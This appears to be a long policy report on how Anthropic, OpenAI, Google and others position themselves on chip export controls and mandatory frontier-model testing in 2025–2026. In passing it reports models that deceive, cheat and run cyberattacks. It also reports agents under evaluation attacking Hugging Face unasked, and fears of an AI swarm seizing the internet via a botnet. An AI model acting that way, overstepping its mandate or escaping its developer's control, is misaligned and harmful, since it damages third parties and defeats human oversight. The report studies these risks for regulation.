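Anthropic imagines two futures for 2028. In the better one, an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules. In the worse one, Chinese models are a few months behind, so private companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

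To support this, the company points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers have taken fewer precautions, but the argument depends on American developers taking fewer precautions when the gap narrows, which the figures do not show.

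A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Amodei addressed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He recalled seeing little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it.

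Two developments had persuaded Amodei that this work needed more time. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents under evaluation had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

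Anthropic will not separate the two policies because if American developers slowed down by a year or two while Chinese developers did not, they would lose all or most of the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes to gain, and far more than the several-month lead it thinks they have now. The loss might be smaller, since developers that rely on distillation slow down when the models they copy improve more slowly. Amodei's plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, but he wants to keep the export controls in place during negotiations. A separate dispute is whether a lead makes safety easier or whether trying to gain one makes the race worse.

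### From disclosure to required tests

Chip controls do nothing about the race among American companies. Amodei has long hoped that competition would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice, attracts staff because of it, and pushes its competitors to follow. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. But he concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that ignores the rest can endanger the public. This is his main reason for wanting a law.

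He did not always want a strict testing law. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that would have made developers test their models. He explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that by 2023 it was clear that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but unclear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written too early could impose pointless work and miss the real risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When it set requirements in advance, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were left out. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a statute, which Congress has to amend, than in a company's own policy.

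In 2025, therefore, Anthropic asked that developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this information to write narrower rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and in early 2026 it supported a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for more government testing of models for national-security risks and for the government to be better equipped to do it, but not for a law under which a failed test could stop a release.

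In June 2026, Amodei wrote that "it is time to go beyond transparency". He attributes the change mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

His stated reason for moving from disclosure to testing is consistent with his earlier reason for waiting, since he had always said that binding rules should follow evidence. But it covers only part of his proposal. In the same essay he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". By his own account, only the danger from cyberattacks had clearly arrived, so his worry about premature rules still applied to the others. A few months later, the Hugging Face incident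 strengthened his case on loss of control.

### Testing models like aircraft

The June essay compares frontier models to cars, drugs and especially aircraft, which are all useful products that can kill many people if designed badly. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it, and can ground the whole fleet if a fault appears later. Amodei wants the government to have similar power to block or reverse a model's release. His proposal, which Anthropic published as a legislative framework alongside the essay, has five parts.

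Testing would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though the essay doesn't specify the amount. Such a threshold spares small companies and is easy to check, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. But compute is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is, which was one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

A qualified third party would test models for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. Automated research is included because a model that could do AI research by itself might produce more dangerous successors before anyone had examined them. Officials could not block a model for other reasons, such as dislike of its politics or fear of its effect on jobs.

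Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would do the testing. Amodei calls the second arrangement "regulatory markets". Private testers could probably hire specialists faster than an agency could, but they would rely on developers for business, so how well this works would depend heavily on how strictly the government inspects them.

If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government could "block or deter" deployment. This power would have to come with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

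Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft, hire people to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them, and report safety incidents promptly.

The comparison with aircraft suggests that models would need approval before release, but Amodei's list makes only the test compulsory, and the government has to act if it wants to stop a model. A more basic difference is that aviation regulators have decades of crash investigations behind their standards, while no one has a comparable record of how AI models fail. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, which would call for tougher rules.

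### Models that nobody can recall

In July 2026 Amodei said that he wanted chip controls and testing, and that he had never sought the ban on open-weight models that critics often suspect Anthropic of wanting. A testing law would bind American companies that publish weights, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from posting a model online. Chip controls could limit how capable that model was.

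For a developer in the United States, much depends on how the test works. Once people have copied a model's weights, the power to reverse its release is useless, so only a test before release can prevent harm. That test would also have to be harder because, as Anthropic stresses, users can remove the safeguards. A tester would need to measure what the model can do without them, preferably after the kind of further training that someone who wants to misuse it might do.

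Suppose two companies build equally capable models, both of which could give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. One company keeps its weights private, blocks dangerous requests and watches for misuse, so its model might reasonably pass a mandatory test. The other publishes its weights and could not offer the same protection, so its model ought to fail. A testing law would then allow most open-weight models but forbid the most capable ones once they crossed a dangerous threshold. This differs from a general ban, and the reason for it is sound, but it would have much the same effect on a company whose business depends on publishing its best model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it would not face that restriction.

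### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company's name does not appear in the text (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a spokesperson confirmed that the draft came from Anthropic. The spokesperson said it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

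The 37-page draft was unfinished, with blanks for the penalties and an empty section for findings. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand H100 chips running at peak speed could perform that many operations in about 12 days. The draft identified the largest developers by a second threshold, $500 million in revenue. Outside evaluators would examine developers and their models every 180 days.

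The procedure for stopping a dangerous model was much narrower:

1. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department.
2. Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case.
3. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
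4. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Safety advocates were furious about the draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out three main complaints. The first is that evaluators would register with Commerce but certify their own competence, without a licence or official standards. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A fixed fee does not prevent this, since an evaluator who gives bad news may not be hired again. In June Amodei had asked for evaluators that the government authorised and inspected, but the draft dropped that protection.

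The court procedure drew the strongest reaction. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, the court had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a test before release can show that a model would help someone make a weapon but can seldom show that somebody is about to make one. A model could therefore fail its test badly without meeting the legal standard for a block.

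The third complaint was about pre-emption. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving laws on matters such as child safety alone, as would the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require independent audits. Unlike that bill, the draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Commerce could not have tightened the rules later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only Congress could have done so, and Amodei had opened his June essay by complaining about how slowly Congress acts.

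Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, though not clearly better than passing no law. Requiring a court order protects companies from officials who might abuse the power to block models, and Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the government restricted foreign access to one of its models in June. But the draft could keep that protection without making a court ignore the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market or having evaluators vouch for themselves.

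Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, such as Amodei's proposals on pacing, which were too new for the company to have decided whether they could become legislation. He also conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz objected that a draft from a leading developer shows legislators what that developer would settle for.

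On 7 December Amodei went further, acknowledging mistakes and saying that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That may well be true, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the draft as the company's established policy. The draft is useful evidence because bill text is more specific than an essay, and in it Anthropic's staff chose a weaker form of testing than their chief executive had called for in public.

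### The five principles of 30 November

In his November essay Amodei offered an "early outline" of federal legislation, just before Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
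2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would run mandatory tests. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each frontier company and check its safety practices. Banking supervisors sometimes work this way, and Anthropic has already begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily.
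4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model might have to wait for a set period before its developer could use it to improve future models.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The testing principle restores the licensing that the October draft had left out, and it replaces imminent danger with unacceptable risk.

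| | June essay | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies, or bodies they license |
| Grounds for a block | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public |
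| Who decides | The government, with protections against favouritism | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What it can stop | Release, including afterwards | Release or use, for 45 days at first | Release, internal use and training |

The largest change is the extension to unreleased models. Testing before release comes too late for some of the dangers that worry Amodei most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, and a model that helps build its successor does so inside the company, so a law that applied only from release would miss both cases.

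The outline leaves several of the hardest details open, including how regulators would recognise a model with "significantly greater capabilities" and how they would measure the pace of a whole industry. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted two delays of its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research meant to improve later models, and it has postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the postponement at six weeks or more. These delays hold back the company's own work, so they count for more than a statement of principle. But they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and the company can abandon them whenever it likes.

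The stricter the domestic rules become, the more the argument depends on keeping China behind. Amodei therefore attached a longer list of conditions than in earlier essays: controls on chips and chipmaking machines, a block on remote access to data centres, action against distillation, and strong protection for model weights and research secrets. Theft of the weights could undo the other measures fastest. A Chinese developer that copied a finished American model would not need to train its own, and the American lead would disappear until the next model was built. Amodei therefore wants auditors to run simulated cyberattacks on American developers to see whether a thief could steal the weights.

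## OpenAI's changing positions on chip exports and required tests

OpenAI has changed its position on both mandatory testing and chip export controls since 2023. On testing, it first asked for licences, then defended voluntary tests, and now wants the law to require them. On chips, it backed strict controls on China in early 2025 and said less and less about them over the next year and a half, until a news report in November 2026 described it as supporting action in Congress. OpenAI has given reasons for its changes on testing, but its main policy texts from 2026 do not explain why it grew quieter about chips.

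### From licences to voluntary tests

OpenAI made its strictest request in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities and audits by independent experts. This was at least as strict as release approval, because the agency could stop a model before it was finished. His written testimony was more cautious and allowed for registration instead of licensing.

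In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their models, arguing that the federal government should handle risks to national security. In a March 2025 filing for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", rather than asking it to require tests. Participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on frontier models, citing SB 1047 as an example.

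Two months later Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how a European-style system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman, who had proposed government approval two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous".

Lehane's filing cites competition with China as the reason. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he argued that such laws would burden American developers while Chinese ones escaped enforcement. He also wrote that DeepSeek's new model showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Axios (2025), which interviewed Lehane that week, reported that the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and victory over China. Lehane told Axios that it was time to speed up AI policy for the Trump era. His argument was stronger against state laws than against a federal test. Fifty sets of state rules could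 well slow a company down, but a single national agency, which Altman had asked for in 2023, would not create that problem.

### Required tests without a veto

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states. In August 2025 it was still warning California against overreach, arguing that federal bodies could carry out safety tests "that a state simply cannot do" (OpenAI, 2025). By May 2026 Lehane was promoting "reverse federalism", in which a "critical mass" of states pass similar safety laws that Congress can later copy. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described the aim as laws "that the industry can live with". But OpenAI also endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory third-party audits to disclosure rules like those of California and New York. Encode's Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised.

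The company returned to required federal testing on 2 June 2026, the day after the White House ordered its voluntary review of new models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for legislation, sets out the process in stages:

1. Congress would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, permanent and give it money, freedom to hire specialists quickly, and access to classified computers.
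2. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine their abilities, their safeguards and the risk that remained.
3. CAISI would recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.
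4. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This is a mild form of mandatory testing, because no result can stop a release. The blueprint would also require two kinds of review that do not depend on a release. An outside firm would audit each large developer every year to check that it followed its own safety framework. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the developer's technology, including powerful models used only internally, and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

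In Washington that week, Altman urged legislators to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department, with experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman opposed giving the government the power to refuse a release, but OpenAI had asked for required tests in its blueprint two days earlier and did so again in its public policy agenda of 3 June. Stanciuc's reading of his remarks as an argument for keeping tests voluntary therefore cannot be right as an account of OpenAI's position. Lehane welcomed the White House order but told Politico that CAISI should run the evaluations, as SiliconANGLE reported.

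The requirement could have little effect for two reasons. The blueprint does not specify who would decide that CAISI was ready, so the mandatory stage might never begin. And if CAISI had too few staff to finish testing on time, developers could release their models untested. The additional funding OpenAI requested would reduce that risk, but Congress can cut an agency's budget in any year without changing the testing law.

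### Mandatory rules and particular bills

OpenAI's language became more urgent on 9 September, about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. His reasons were the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

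Some of the new requests seem to be responses to the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. If a model broke through another organisation's security during development or testing, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing.

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a compulsory "alignment-evaluation gate" before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Lehane had used that phrase for OpenAI's own evaluation of whether Astra acted as its developers intended, which Astra had to pass before it became widely available inside the company. Lehane's request for evaluation before public release came from the June blueprint, which he cited as the path to federal law.

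Lehane did go further than the blueprint in one respect, writing that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". In June, OpenAI had left each release decision to the developer. His proposal would give governments a much stronger role, though he did not explain who would enforce the bars or what would happen to a company that continued anyway.

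| Date | Source | Testing requested | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | Release approval, through licences | Yes |
| March 2025 | Lehane's filing to the White House | Voluntary testing | No |
| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Mandatory testing, once CAISI is ready | No |
| September 2026 | Lehane's call for national rules | Mandatory testing | Unclear, because governments would set points at which development should slow or stop |

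On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors, including rules on their independence. SB 1119 covers children's use of companion chatbots. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards, which makes it harder for someone with a dangerous design from an AI model to obtain the DNA. As Lehane describes them, none of the four would require a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it, but the first two would help create the assessors that a later testing law would need. Stanciuc reports that Governor Newsom signed two of the four that week.

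Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also listed California's SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", although Stanciuc says the company opposed it at first.

On 15 September Lehane told legislators that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, in particular its mandatory third-party audits, though the company did not endorse the whole bill. CBS News called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind. The June blueprint had already proposed one, but OpenAI was now supporting it in a bill that Congress could pass. Gold and Wu found OpenAI to be the company "most supportive" of the separate Senate Commerce Committee talks, which Anthropic and safety groups distrusted. In July Lehane had also praised a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte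 and Lori Trahan. Praising three rival measures keeps OpenAI welcome in every negotiation but does little to show which version it would fight for. Lehane defends this approach by saying that Congress "cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good".

### The case for one national standard

The best argument for OpenAI's version of testing is that the federal government is better equipped to test than the states are. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon requires specialists, secure computers and, for some questions, secret information about real weapons. The federal government has all of these and no state does. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states should therefore avoid "highly technical reviews" and decisions about national security. If each state ran its own tests, developers would repeat much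 the same work for less competent examiners.

Lehane also wants the rules to depend on what a model can do, and to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. Rules based on capability would address one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that small models can be dangerous too, but they would be harder to apply than rules based on compute. Many of a model's abilities become known only through testing, so regulators may need a preliminary test to decide which developers must take the main one.

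There are also serious arguments for refusing to let CAISI block a model. Security teams want the newest models so that they can find flaws in software before attackers do, and a slow approval could leave them exposed. CAISI is young, and a mistaken refusal by inexperienced officials would seriously harm a company. Publishing CAISI's findings also puts some pressure on developers. If CAISI reported that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon and the company released it anyway, customers, journalists and courts would know that the company had been warned. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", meaning broad immunity from lawsuits that would remove much of that pressure.

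This approach is weakest in the worst cases, because lawsuits deter a company that expects to survive the harm and pay for it, and they do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Lehane wrote in July that stronger federal testing should shift safety "toward preventing harm before it occurs". But a test that cannot stop a release prevents harm only if the developer heeds the result. Amodei's November principles cover developers that ignore it, since the government could block a release for unacceptable risk.

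Critics explain OpenAI's support less generously. In her September article, Stanciuc wrote that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal framework, once in place, would pre-empt state laws on the same risks, so the company would escape any stricter rules a state later passed. Still, a wish to please the White House cannot account for the whole change, because the administration had chosen a voluntary review and OpenAI asked Congress for a mandatory one.

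### From strict controls to a single line

On chips, OpenAI gave its most detailed position in the March 2025 filing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew two months later, sorted countries into three groups. Lehane proposed to keep the groups but change who belonged in them:

- **Tier I** would take in all countries that committed to using AI democratically and posed little risk of passing chips on. They could buy American computing power without a national cap.
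- **Tier II** would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China. They would face stricter security rules until they improved.
- **Tier III** would consist of China and a few countries aligned with it, which the rules would bar from American AI systems altogether.

He also wanted the United States to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips. OpenAI therefore favoured tight controls on China and looser ones for almost everyone else.

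By October 2025, OpenAI's main concern had moved to electricity. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap": China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, along with tax credits, faster permits and a strategic reserve of materials such as copper. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter also asked the government to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. Export law also covers technical information, which a developer may want to share with testers abroad, so this request does not necessarily involve selling chips to China.

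In May, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress that compute was "the most critical resource" for a nation's control of its future. He wanted the government to secure a dedicated supply for its own use, modelled on its emergency oil reserve, and made no request about exports. A week later, the federal blueprint covered export controls in one sentence, which called on policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in computing and energy. It did not name China. The public policy agenda of 3 June left export controls out, as did Lehane's long September essay.

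The June sentence did not reverse OpenAI's earlier position, because in calling for stronger controls and fewer loopholes, the company was asking for more than the law then provided. But OpenAI did not name a chip or a bill, so the sentence was of little use to anyone trying to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act.

On 20 October Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China. Stan quotes a congressional aide who said that OpenAI's officials used to be "with us on this" but were now "a bit more fuzzy". He also quotes a lobbyist who said, "They got the message", and explained that nobody wanted to challenge the president. OpenAI also has close ties with Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in it in February. Anthropic, by contrast, left a large trade group in September because the group was trying to soften the chip bills.

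The anonymous aides wanted OpenAI's help and so had a reason to complain when it stayed quiet, but OpenAI's own texts support their main point. The political explanation also fits the dates. Favouring strict controls on China meant agreeing with the US government in March 2025, but after President Trump approved H200 sales that December, it would have meant opposing one of his deals. None of this proves why OpenAI's executives made their choices, and they may have cared more about power stations and testing.

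This quiet had ended by 13 November, when Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI supported an initiative in Congress against China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). OpenAI waited until after the midterm elections, when Nvidia was losing its political protection, but it acted before the rush of Republican promises that followed the House committee's release of its licensing records on 19 November. Seyfferth's site had reported on 12 November that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds. General support for an initiative is a smaller commitment than OpenAI's detailed filing of March 2025. A signed letter naming the bills and provisions it wanted would be much stronger evidence of a return to that position.

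### Spreading American AI abroad

OpenAI has been more consistent about how it thinks the competition with China will be won. In the March 2025 filing, Lehane called the strategy "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible should build on American AI. Most countries make neither advanced chips nor frontier models and must import them. Once a country's companies and ministries have built their systems around one supplier's chips and software, switching is expensive, and the supplier gains influence over security and technical standards. Lehane expected China to use its Belt and Road investment programme to press Chinese models on countries that need money for infrastructure. US limits on what those countries can buy may drive them to Huawei and DeepSeek.

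This argument overlaps with OpenAI's case for testing. Foreign governments will hesitate to put AI they don't trust into hospitals or power grids, and Lehane wrote in September that a technical lead "will matter little" without that trust. Altman has proposed an American-led international forum that would set safety standards and give countries that follow them access to American AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI can support similar policies for different reasons. Anthropic wants a lead over China because it would leave time for safety work, and chip controls are its main way of getting one. OpenAI argues that good safety rules help American AI spread, which would be true even if China had plenty of chips. OpenAI's argument depends less on chip controls, so the company can more easily stop supporting them when they become politically awkward.

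As OpenAI recognised in its filing, selling more American chips around the world under the plan would create more places from which they could be smuggled to China or rented to Chinese developers over the internet. National caps would have limited the damage in any one country. Without them, enforcement depends on screening buyers and inspecting data centres. OpenAI proposed security conditions and, for Tier II countries, tracking features built into the hardware, similar to the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia argues that spreading American AI should include selling to China, whereas OpenAI in 2025 wanted to supply nearly every country except China and its allies.

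### A limit on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his principles for federal legislation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

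A pre-release test checks a finished model for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. The proposed limit would apply to general ability, whether or not anyone had found a danger, and could stop a company from building a model at all. A model could be well below the limit and still fail a test for biological weapons, or pass every test and still exceed the limit. The limit would also put the burden of proof on the developer, as would the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, but developers would enforce it on one another without waiting for a law.

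Such an agreement needs a common measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity. A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little computation and doesn't require experts to mark the answers, but companies would have to use the same hidden text, since a model trained on it would score far too well.

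Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also predicted that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

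Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, which may be one reason OpenAI's blueprint asked for "legal certainty" when developers cooperate on safety. And an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, so its members would fall behind any that did not hold back. How far behind they fell would depend partly on how many advanced chips China could get.

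## Where Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI stand

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI have said less about chip controls and testing than Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft gave detailed views on chip exports in 2025. Meta has argued mainly about testing and open-weight models, Amazon has reportedly lobbied in private, and xAI's positions come mostly from short posts by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also cloud companies, which rent out the computing power of AI chips in their data centres, often to customers in other countries.

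### Google

Google's fullest statement on chips is its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed on 13 March for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google supported "balanced" export controls and accepted the security aims of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

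The burden came from limits on where a cloud company could put its chips. Under the rule, American companies that met security standards could build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. A company with a fast-growing business in India could have reached the 7% limit even if its data centres there were highly secure.

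Google also wanted BIS to have more money, better tools for catching smugglers and a faster licensing process. It did not name any chip that China should or should not be able to buy. According to Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), Google had taken no position by November 2025 on the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Google belongs to a trade group that lobbied against the chip bills in September 2026, but its own view of the bills is unclear.

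On testing, Google's public position has changed more. In the March 2025 filing it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models and to develop security standards with industry, but not to require tests. Then, on 14 July 2026, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a requirement himself. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the eye of a federal regulator. His plan has two stages:

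1. Developers voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
2. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The U.S.-led global AI watchdog that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, whereas California's law uses training compute. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country. Industry would provide most of the money, though Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

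The second stage amounts to release approval by an industry-funded body instead of a government agency. It would be stricter than Amodei's June proposal, which would let a release go ahead unless the government stopped it. The first stage would be much weaker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the two plans at their start, when Amodei's agency could already block a release but Hassabis's body would rely on volunteers. Hassabis set no date for the change and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so the strict stage might never arrive. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

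In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) sets out the main objection to the model Hassabis chose, which is that an oversight body may favour the companies that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that pay for it, and its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than compliance. The problem could be worse in AI because FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, while an AI body would depend on a handful and losing even one could damage its budget.

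Hassabis published the plan as a personal essay, which commits Google less than a filing or support for a bill would. Google has more at stake in a testing law than the other four companies. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would apply to the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

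### Microsoft

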